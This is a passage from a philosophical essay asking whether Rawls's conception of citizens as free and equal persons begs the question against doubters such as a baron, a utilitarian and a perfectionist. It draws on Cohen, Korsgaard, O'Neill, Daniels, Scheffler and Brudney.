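Lena would still be outside, because an honest examiner with perfect information would give her 40. Her exclusion is therefore a fault in the conception, if it is a fault at all. The fault also lies in the conception when a test accurately measures the wrong thing. In the nineteenth century, British officials took Aboriginal Australians' refusal to settle and farm as evidence that they could not be civilized. More accurate records of who farmed would not have helped, because the mistake was to regard farming as a sign of reason.

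John Stuart Mill's defence of British despotism in India seems to contain both faults. He misjudged the facts when he thought that Indians were not yet ready to govern themselves. He also thought that people had to reach a certain stage of improvement before they had a claim to liberty, which gave him a reason to judge their readiness at all. Phillips's strongest point is that conditions give people a reason to make such judgments. Even if a threshold would include the right people when applied perfectly, those who apply it are usually already included.

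Mills nevertheless wanted to keep the liberal conception of the person. In *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017), he argued for extending it in earnest to those it had excluded and for using it to demand redress. Phillips would remove the conditions altogether, which would help Lena but might not have helped Douglass. The American Declaration of Independence says that "all men are created equal" and mentions no test of reason or character. Yet in the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney conceded that these words seemed to cover the whole human family but ruled that they were not meant to include enslaved Africans.

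## Whether the conception of the person begs the question

Someone who agreed with Taney would have rejected any argument that began by calling everyone a free and equal person. He might have complained that it assumed what it was supposed to prove, and some of Rawls's critics have made a similar complaint. The complaint is hard to assess because every valid argument assumes its conclusion in some sense. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so the conclusion adds nothing to them.

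An argument begs the question when it depends on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. Suppose a shopkeeper doubts that she took in 940 last week. Her bookkeeper adds up each day's receipts and gets 940. The receipts already fixed the total, but the sum is still a good argument because she has reason to trust each receipt independently of the total. If the bookkeeper had lost Friday's receipt and filled in whatever figure brought the total to 940, the shopkeeper would have learned nothing from the sum, because her only reason to accept that figure would be the total she doubts.

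The same argument can beg the question against one person but not another. If the shopkeeper's partner remembers Friday's takings, he has a reason to accept the figure, but the shopkeeper does not. An argument can also fail to convince someone without begging the question, as when the shopkeeper refuses to believe a valid receipt.

### Three doubters

Rawls's full argument for equal basic liberties goes through the original position, but a short version is enough to show where people can disagree:

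1. Citizens are free and equal persons, who have the two moral powers and an interest in exercising them.
2. A society should therefore secure for each citizen, on the same terms, the conditions for exercising these powers.
3. The basic liberties are among those conditions.
4. So a society should secure the same basic liberties for every citizen.

A baron might think his family should govern the valley because of its noble birth. He can hardly deny that his tenants have the two moral powers, since he makes them swear oaths and blames them for breaking their word. But he can accept that part of the first premise and still deny that the tenants are his equals. If he says they are too ignorant to judge public affairs, teaching them to read would test his claim. If he says that birth matters in itself, the argument begs the question against him, because it gives him no reason to accept the equal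 standing he denies. He might be embarrassed to be asked whether he would give up his seat if he learned that a nurse had swapped him with the miller's son, but he could answer yes.

A utilitarian can accept the first premise and reject the second. Like Hare, he thinks society treats people as equals by giving everyone's interests the same weight, even if the greatest total then requires a few people to have less liberty. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, reads Rawls as using a contract to rule this out, because each party has a veto and nobody will agree to be the one who loses. But behind the veil of ignorance everyone reaches the same conclusion, so nobody would use a veto. Rawls needs a further reason for the second premise, such as his claim that people have convictions they could not trade for income.

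The perfectionist, who holds that the state should promote the best lives, can reject the third premise. She may agree that everyone has an equal claim to a good life and needs to be able to think about how to live. But suppose a church teaches its members to despise all learning. She might say that closing it would help them exercise their powers, so they don't need the freedom to join it. We can argue with her without assuming that she is wrong. She has to trust officials to decide which churches stunt their members, and there are good historical reasons not to. That may persuade her to protect the liberty in practice, although she will still think its value depends on the lives it leads to.

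### Adjusting the choice situation

Rawls is open about having designed the original position with a result in mind. In section 20 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says he would like the argument to be a kind of "moral geometry", in which the principles follow strictly from the description of the choice. But he also supposes that for every traditional conception of justice, some description of the choice would lead to it. The people choosing could be individuals or heads of families, know everything about themselves or nothing, and be indifferent to one another or perfectly altruistic. A few pages later he says that we want to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution".

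Rawls's treatment of saving for future generations is an example. The representatives know that they all belong to the same generation, though not which one. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the representatives decide can change that, so they could agree that nobody has to save for later generations. Rawls considers this the wrong result, so he changes the description. He suggests that the representatives might care about their descendants, or that they might have to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

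Adjusting the description in this way need not be cheating. A grocer who calibrates her scales with a one-kilogram weight cannot then use them to prove that the weight is one kilogram, but she can use them to weigh potatoes. Rawls similarly adjusts the original position to fit people's firm conviction that religious persecution is unjust. The original position therefore gives a persecutor no new reason to stop, but someone who shares the conviction and is unsure how to distribute wealth may learn something from it.

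However, a description of the choice that gives the right result about persecution could still give the wrong one about taxes. For example, two descriptions might both lead the representatives to secure the basic liberties, but one might then lead them to maximize average income and the other to maximize the lowest income. To decide between such descriptions, we need reasons for the conditions under which the representatives choose. Rawls accepts this, since he also wants the conditions to seem reasonable in themselves.

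Some of Rawls's conditions pass this test easily. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, and for the same reason people should not choose rules to suit their own interests. It also seems fair to ask each generation to follow a rule it would want earlier ones to have followed. Apart from the result, there is less reason to assume that representatives care about their descendants, since they care about nobody else. In an early review, Pettit doubted that people of every background would make the choice Rawls expected, which he thought reflected an upbringing common in Western democracies.

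### Primary goods and shared ways of life

In "Rawls on Justice" (1973), Nagel found a less obvious bias. He objected that primary goods are much more useful for some ways of life than for others.

Suppose fifty potters share a workshop and their meals, and need at least forty members to keep the workshop open. When a factory opens nearby, eleven of them leave for better wages, the workshop closes, and the other thirty-nine take jobs at the factory too. The thirty-nine now have higher incomes and the same liberties, so they have more primary goods, but they have lost the life they wanted. A nearby painter who wants only quiet and money for canvas loses nothing when the workshop closes.

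Other early critics also developed the objection. As *Rawls's Instrumentalism* explains, Adina Schwartz imagined a person who leaves the original position, discovers that she is a socialist, and finds it unacceptable to live in a society organized around the desire for more wealth. Michael Teitelman argued that the whole derivation of the principles was circular, because Rawls had built an individualistic view of human nature into his description of the people choosing them.

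Rawls had pointed out in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. This answers the objection of a monk who wishes to be poor, but not that of the potters or the socialist, since a potter, for example, can turn down the factory's wages but cannot make his friends do the same.

Rawls gave a better answer in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He argued that principles of justice should be fair to persons but need not give every way of life an equal chance of surviving. The eleven potters who left were entitled to leave. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Kymlicka distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberal states favour individualistic lives, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. A liberal state should not justify its laws by claiming that one way of life is better than another, but liberalism doesn't require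 its laws to affect all ways of life equally. The potters also need resources as much as the painter does, since kilns are expensive.

Kis thinks the original argument can't be defended with this kind of answer. The representatives in *A Theory of Justice* know almost nothing about the people they represent except that these people prefer more primary goods to fewer. If the goods do not suit everyone's aims, a representative has no reason to assume that more of them would be better for the person she represents. Kis therefore thinks the argument depends on a neutrality it cannot have.

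This seems to be a serious problem for the 1971 version. Rawls later defines primary goods by what free and equal citizens need, which makes the bias an explicit part of his conception of the person. Whether that conception begs the question against the thirty-nine potters depends on what they think about leaving. If each of them would want to be free to leave if they came to hate pottery, they have their own reason to accept the principle that allowed the eleven to leave. If they would gladly have given up that freedom to keep the workshop open, they reject the premise, and the definition of primary goods gives them no reason to accept it.

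### Facts and principles

G. A. Cohen's article "Facts and Principles" (2003) suggests a dilemma for anyone who argues from a conception of the person. If the conception states a fact about people, it supports a principle of justice only because some other principle makes that fact matter. If it does not state a fact, it is already a principle, so the argument has a principle among its premises.

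Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, explain the reasoning with Cohen's own example. Someone believes that people should keep their promises, because only then can others safely pursue their projects. If we ask why that fact matters, she may answer that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She could believe this even if promises helped no one's projects, so this second principle does not depend on the first fact. If it depends on another fact, such as that people are happy only when they can pursue their projects, she needs a third principle, that we should promote people's happiness. Cohen thinks this chain of explanation must end, because a person who could never finish explaining would not know why she held her principles. He also thinks it cannot end with a fact, because one could always ask why that fact matters. As Bertram (2003) puts it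 in *Cohen on facts and principles*, some of the principles on which people ground their moral commitments must hold however the world happens to be.

By this argument, the fact that most people can revise their aims supports the freedom to leave a church only if people who can revise their aims ought to be free to revise them.

Cohen took Rawls to deny that any principles are independent of facts. Mandle (2003) replies in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism* that Rawls does not hold this view. Rawls did not think that his procedure produced everything in his theory; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* explains, the procedure starts from an ideal that it has not constructed. A passage in *A Theory of Justice* even resembles Cohen's argument. Rawls considers letting the representatives choose a package of conceptions of justice, for example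 one for poor societies and another for rich ones. He excludes such packages partly because one would naturally ask what principle matches the conceptions to the circumstances, and that principle would be the real conception of justice.

*How Insensitive* questions how much Cohen's argument explains. It objects that turning "this fact supports this principle" into "if this is a fact, then follow this principle" is trivial. To explain why one should not wake a sleeping baby, for instance, one can describe how tired the baby is and how miserable it will be if it wakes. Saying that one should not wake babies if they are tired adds little. The article accepts that a more general principle can sometimes explain why a fact matters, but holds that describing something valuable in light of the facts can also explain it.

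Ronzoni and Valentini accept that chains of reasons may end in a principle that does not depend on facts, but argue that it can be a principle of method, which tells people how to choose principles rather than how to act. They propose that a theorist should not start from assumptions that no one can plausibly claim to know are true. They add that nobody has compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, or that they do not. They conclude that people should not base principles on such facts and need a fair procedure instead.

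Cohen had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that Rawls designs the original position around the idea that persons should be regarded as free and equal, which is a substantive principle and not just a method. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that the idea can be understood as a method. They imagine three people who have to live together. One believes in hierarchy, another thinks people with ginger hair should get more, and the third thinks everyone is equal. None can prove the others wrong. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that, since any of the three might be right, it would be irrational for one to impose his view on the rest. The three therefore have to look for terms that all of them can regard as justified. On this account, they treat one another as equals because they are uncertain who is right, without needing to agree that people have equal worth.

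If this argument worked, even the baron would have an independent reason to accept equality. But his uncertainty seems to give him only a reason to listen to his tenants. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should ask a colleague, who may be right, but this does not give the colleague a vote on the treatment. The baron might likewise listen, become less confident, and still govern according to his best guess. To say that he may govern only on terms his tenants can accept is to say that they are entitled to a justification, which is a large part of what he denies.

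Ronzoni and Valentini also hold that some rules, such as a ban on gay marriage, could never get everyone's agreement and so must be unjust. But a sincere opponent of gay marriage might also reject a law permitting it, so the test needs a standard for whose rejection is reasonable. Ronzoni and Valentini admit that they have only sketched how principles for action could come from method alone.

Cohen's dilemma still does not show that arguing from a conception of the person begs the question. In his own example, the principle that we ought to help people pursue their projects is a good reason to keep promises, and someone who saw no point in promises could accept it. Whether such an argument begs the question depends on whether the doubter has a reason to accept the more general principle. The utilitarian already accepts that persons are equal and doubts only what follows from it. Johannsen,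 in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, notes that Cohen's thesis, if true, makes all fundamental principles independent of facts but does not make all fact-independent principles fundamental. So there might be a further argument for regarding persons as free and equal, even if that principle does not depend on any fact. Gledhill (2010), in *Political Theory and Social Practices*, defends Rawls as looking for foundations within existing social practices, a project Cohen rejects. This may help with doubters who share the practices of a democracy, but the baron does not share them.

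### Leaving things out and making them up

Another charge is that Rawls describes people as having powers that many of them lack. O'Neill (2026), in *The Method of A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out some of what is true of people, from idealization, which ascribes to them something false. Walkers can rely on a map that omits the trees, but they will be misled by one that shows a bridge where there is none.

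Every theory has to abstract, and a sound argument that only leaves things out will apply to people whatever else is true of them. An idealized argument applies only to people who fit the ideal. Suppose a housing law ignores tenants' religion but assumes that every tenant has read and understood a forty-page lease. Ignoring religion is a harmless abstraction here. Assuming that every tenant understood the lease is an idealization, and some tenants will lose their deposits under a clause they could not follow. A landlord can then say that the law treated them fairly, as competent adults who had agreed to the terms. Idealization can therefore beg the question by describing the people who would object as if they had no grounds for objecting.

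Some features of Rawls's theory that look like idealizations are harmless. The assumption that the representatives feel no envy says nothing false about real people, because the representatives are imaginary. It is also true that most adults have the two moral powers to some minimum degree. But the assumption that citizens cooperate fully over a complete life is false of everyone, since, as Kittay pointed out, everyone begins life dependent on others.

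Rawls could reply that his conception is normative, so it does not have to describe people accurately, just as courts presume that defendants are innocent though some are guilty. That seems right, but courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. Treating all citizens as able to take responsibility for their aims needs a reason too, and it has to be one that those who cannot do so would have some cause to accept.

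O'Neill tries to assume less. According to Ronzoni and Valentini, she starts only with agents who are imperfectly rational and depend on one another to some unspecified degree, and does not need to assume that anyone has liberal ideals. She then asks which principles all of these agents could live by. This rules out principles of deception and coercion. For example, someone who is being deceived cannot act on the deceiver's principle.

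It is less clear that O'Neill can rule out the baron's view, because everyone in the valley could act on the principle that people should do the duties of the station they were born to. She could object, often rightly, that tenants usually obey because of threats. But if the tenants sincerely accepted the principle, her test would not obviously give them a vote. She assumes less than Rawls and so begs fewer questions, but her test also seems to leave more disagreements about justice unresolved.

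### Independent support

In 1979, Daniels suggested how to tell when a view of persons really supports a principle. In what he calls wide reflective equilibrium, people adjust background theories, such as a theory of persons, along with their moral judgments and principles. His independence condition requires that the moral judgments supporting the background theories differ to some significant extent from those the principles are meant to fit.

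Without this condition, the background theories would add nothing. If two people testify that the butler stole the silver, but the second only heard it from the first, the court still has only one witness. Similarly, if people believe in free and equal persons only because they already believe in equal liberties, the conception is no further evidence for the liberties. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* examines whether the condition is workable. The condition may be difficult to meet in full, because people's moral beliefs tend to influence one another.

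Part of Rawls's conception does seem to meet it. People hold one another to contracts, demand apologies, and get angry with a friend who breaks a confidence but not with a dog that eats their dinner. They do these things without thinking about freedom of worship or the vote, and in doing them they assume that adults can understand fair terms and change their plans. Even the baron assumes this when he blames his tenants for breaking their oaths.

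The claim of equal standing has much less independent support. Holding someone to a contract does not commit anyone to giving them a say in government. A foreign visitor, for example, can legally rent a car but not vote. The judgments that most directly support equal standing, such as that nobody is born to serve another, are very close to the principles Rawls wants to defend. Daniels's condition therefore gives more support to Rawls's claim that citizens have the two moral powers than to his claim that these powers make them equals.

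### Ideals of the person

In *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person*, Scheffler draws a different lesson from the failure of neutral arguments. He examines some morally neutral facts about persons and concludes that none is enough to select one moral conception, though he allows in a note that someone might find others that are. He thinks moral conceptions rest instead on ideals of the person, views of what sort of person it is worth being. A Kantian, for example, may admire someone who governs her life by principles she could justify to anyone, and a utilitarian may admire someone whose sympathy extends to everyone equally.

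On this view, the baron rejects the first premise because he has a different ideal, perhaps that of the brave and generous lord who protects his people. One can still argue with him about this ideal, for example by asking whether he could keep his self-respect if he knew what his tenants said about him in private, or whether his generosity is worth much when he gives up so little. These questions appeal to things he cares about, though they do not prove him wrong.

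Scheffler (1979), in *Moral Scepticism and Ideals of the Person*, presents his view as a defence of a kind of objectivity and at least the possibility of a kind of universality, though he expects some readers to think he has simply conceded defeat to moral sceptics. If one ideal of the person turned out to attract people everywhere once they understood it, the principles that go with it would have a claim on everyone. Whether such an ideal exists depends partly on what human beings are like, and nobody has shown that one does.

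O'Neill (2012) reports in *Constructivisms in ethics* that critics have a similar doubt about Rawls. They wonder whether he found any stable position between realism, on which moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, and relativism, on which they hold only for people with certain beliefs. He seems close to realism about his conception of the person if everyone has reason to accept it, but if only people raised in democracies do, the principles seem to bind only them.

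In a letter to Hart, Rawls approached the problem by asking how many viable conceptions of the person there are, and C. M. Melenovsky has developed the question into an account of objectivity. The approach is promising because it doesn't require proving that one conception is true. If people examined every conception they could think of and found only one viable, the principles it supports would be objective in a fairly strong sense, since nobody would have a workable alternative. If they found several viable conceptions that all supported certain principles, those principles would be objective to a lesser degree.

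Much depends on what makes a conception viable. One reasonable requirement is that people could live by it while knowing the truth about how their society works. The baron's conception would likely fail this requirement if his tenants obeyed only because they believed that noble blood cured diseases. But the conceptions of a decent utilitarian and a tolerant perfectionist would probably meet it. They would support some of the same liberties as Rawls's conception, though perhaps without giving them strict priority. If "viable" meant "acceptable to people who already regard everyone as an equal", counting the viable conceptions would beg the question again.

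### Whether agents already accept the premise

The problem would be much easier to solve if everyone who acts were already committed to valuing persons, and Kant tried to show something like this. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, argues that Rawls relies heavily on Kant but drops Kant's attempt at a proof, and so cannot show that people share his starting point. In particular, Rawls has no answer to an egoist who admits that she must take the means to her ends but sees no further demand on her. Bird-Pollan adds that several of Rawls's students, including Korsgaard and O'Neill, returned to a metaphysics of sorts to provide an answer.

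Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from ordinary reasons. A teacher stays up late marking essays because she is a teacher. This gives her a reason only as long as she cares about being one, and she could stop caring. But she cannot give up all such identities, because human beings reflect on their desires and need some idea of who they are to decide which ones to act on. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who takes any reason seriously must value being the kind of creature that needs reasons, which she calls valuing one's humanity. She also argues that reasons are essentially public, meaning that people can share them, so a person who values her own humanity must value other people's too.

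This is similar to Gewirth's attempt to derive rights from agency, and the step from oneself to other people is again the hardest. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, described a Mafioso who reflects on his life and feels bound by the code of strength and honour he lives by, but has no respect for humanity in general. Korsgaard replied that his code does bind him in a way, but that if he kept reflecting he would find a deeper obligation to give it up. Perhaps he would, but it is hard to see how he contradicts himself by stopping sooner.

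Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument would not complete the short argument for equal liberties. It would help mainly against the baron, who would have to admit that his tenants matter in the same way he does. The utilitarian and the perfectionist already value humanity in everyone, but they disagree with Rawls about what this requires.

### When two conceptions lead to the same principles

In *Choosing a Conception of the Person*, Brudney compares Rawls's conception of citizens as free and equal with a sentimentalist conception, which gives a central place to people's feelings. Rawls uses the original position to choose principles, while the sentimentalist uses what Brudney calls the impartial citizen standpoint, a variant of the ideal spectator. Brudney argues that this standpoint leads to principles substantially similar to Rawls's two.

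If the principles are the same, they give no one a reason to prefer one conception to the other, so each conception has to be defended separately. But perhaps no one needs to choose between them. A citizen moved by sympathy and a citizen who respects people's moral powers could support the same constitution, as members of Rawls's overlapping consensus do.

The agreement could also make the argument for the principles less likely to beg the question. Someone who cares little for the ability to revise one's aims but cannot bear to see people humiliated now has his own reason to accept the principles. The argument would then beg the question only against people who reject both conceptions.

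Agreement between two conceptions of the person supports principles of justice only if the conceptions are independent. Rawls thought that the traditional impartial spectator would choose utilitarianism, so a spectator who chooses something like his principles must differ from the traditional one in some way. The agreement is evidence if there is a good reason for the difference, such as that a sympathetic person would care especially about the worst suffering, but not if a philosopher changed the spectator only to get Rawls's result. Since Rawls himself supposed that one can design a choice situation for any traditional conception of justice, it is not surprising that two such situations can lead to the same principles.

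Similar principles may also leave room for disagreement in particular cases. A sentimentalist has an obvious reason to include someone like Lena, who can be lonely or frightened whatever she scores on a test of reasoning. Rawls has a more direct reason to protect a contented believer's freedom to change her mind, even if she never misses it. A conception of the person can therefore help us apply a principle or explain why it matters, even when another conception would support the principle equally well.

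Brudney also asks whether it is rational to change one's conception of the person after reading a novel, and whether it matters if the novel is a third-rate thriller. The answer seems to depend on what the reader has learned. Suppose the baron reads a thriller narrated by a steward and realizes that his own steward must have had plans he never dared to mention. The baron has learned something true about his steward, and the bad writing does not make it a worse reason to reconsider. If the book had merely made stewards seem glamorous, he might have changed his mind just as completely, but with no better reason for his new view than for his old one.
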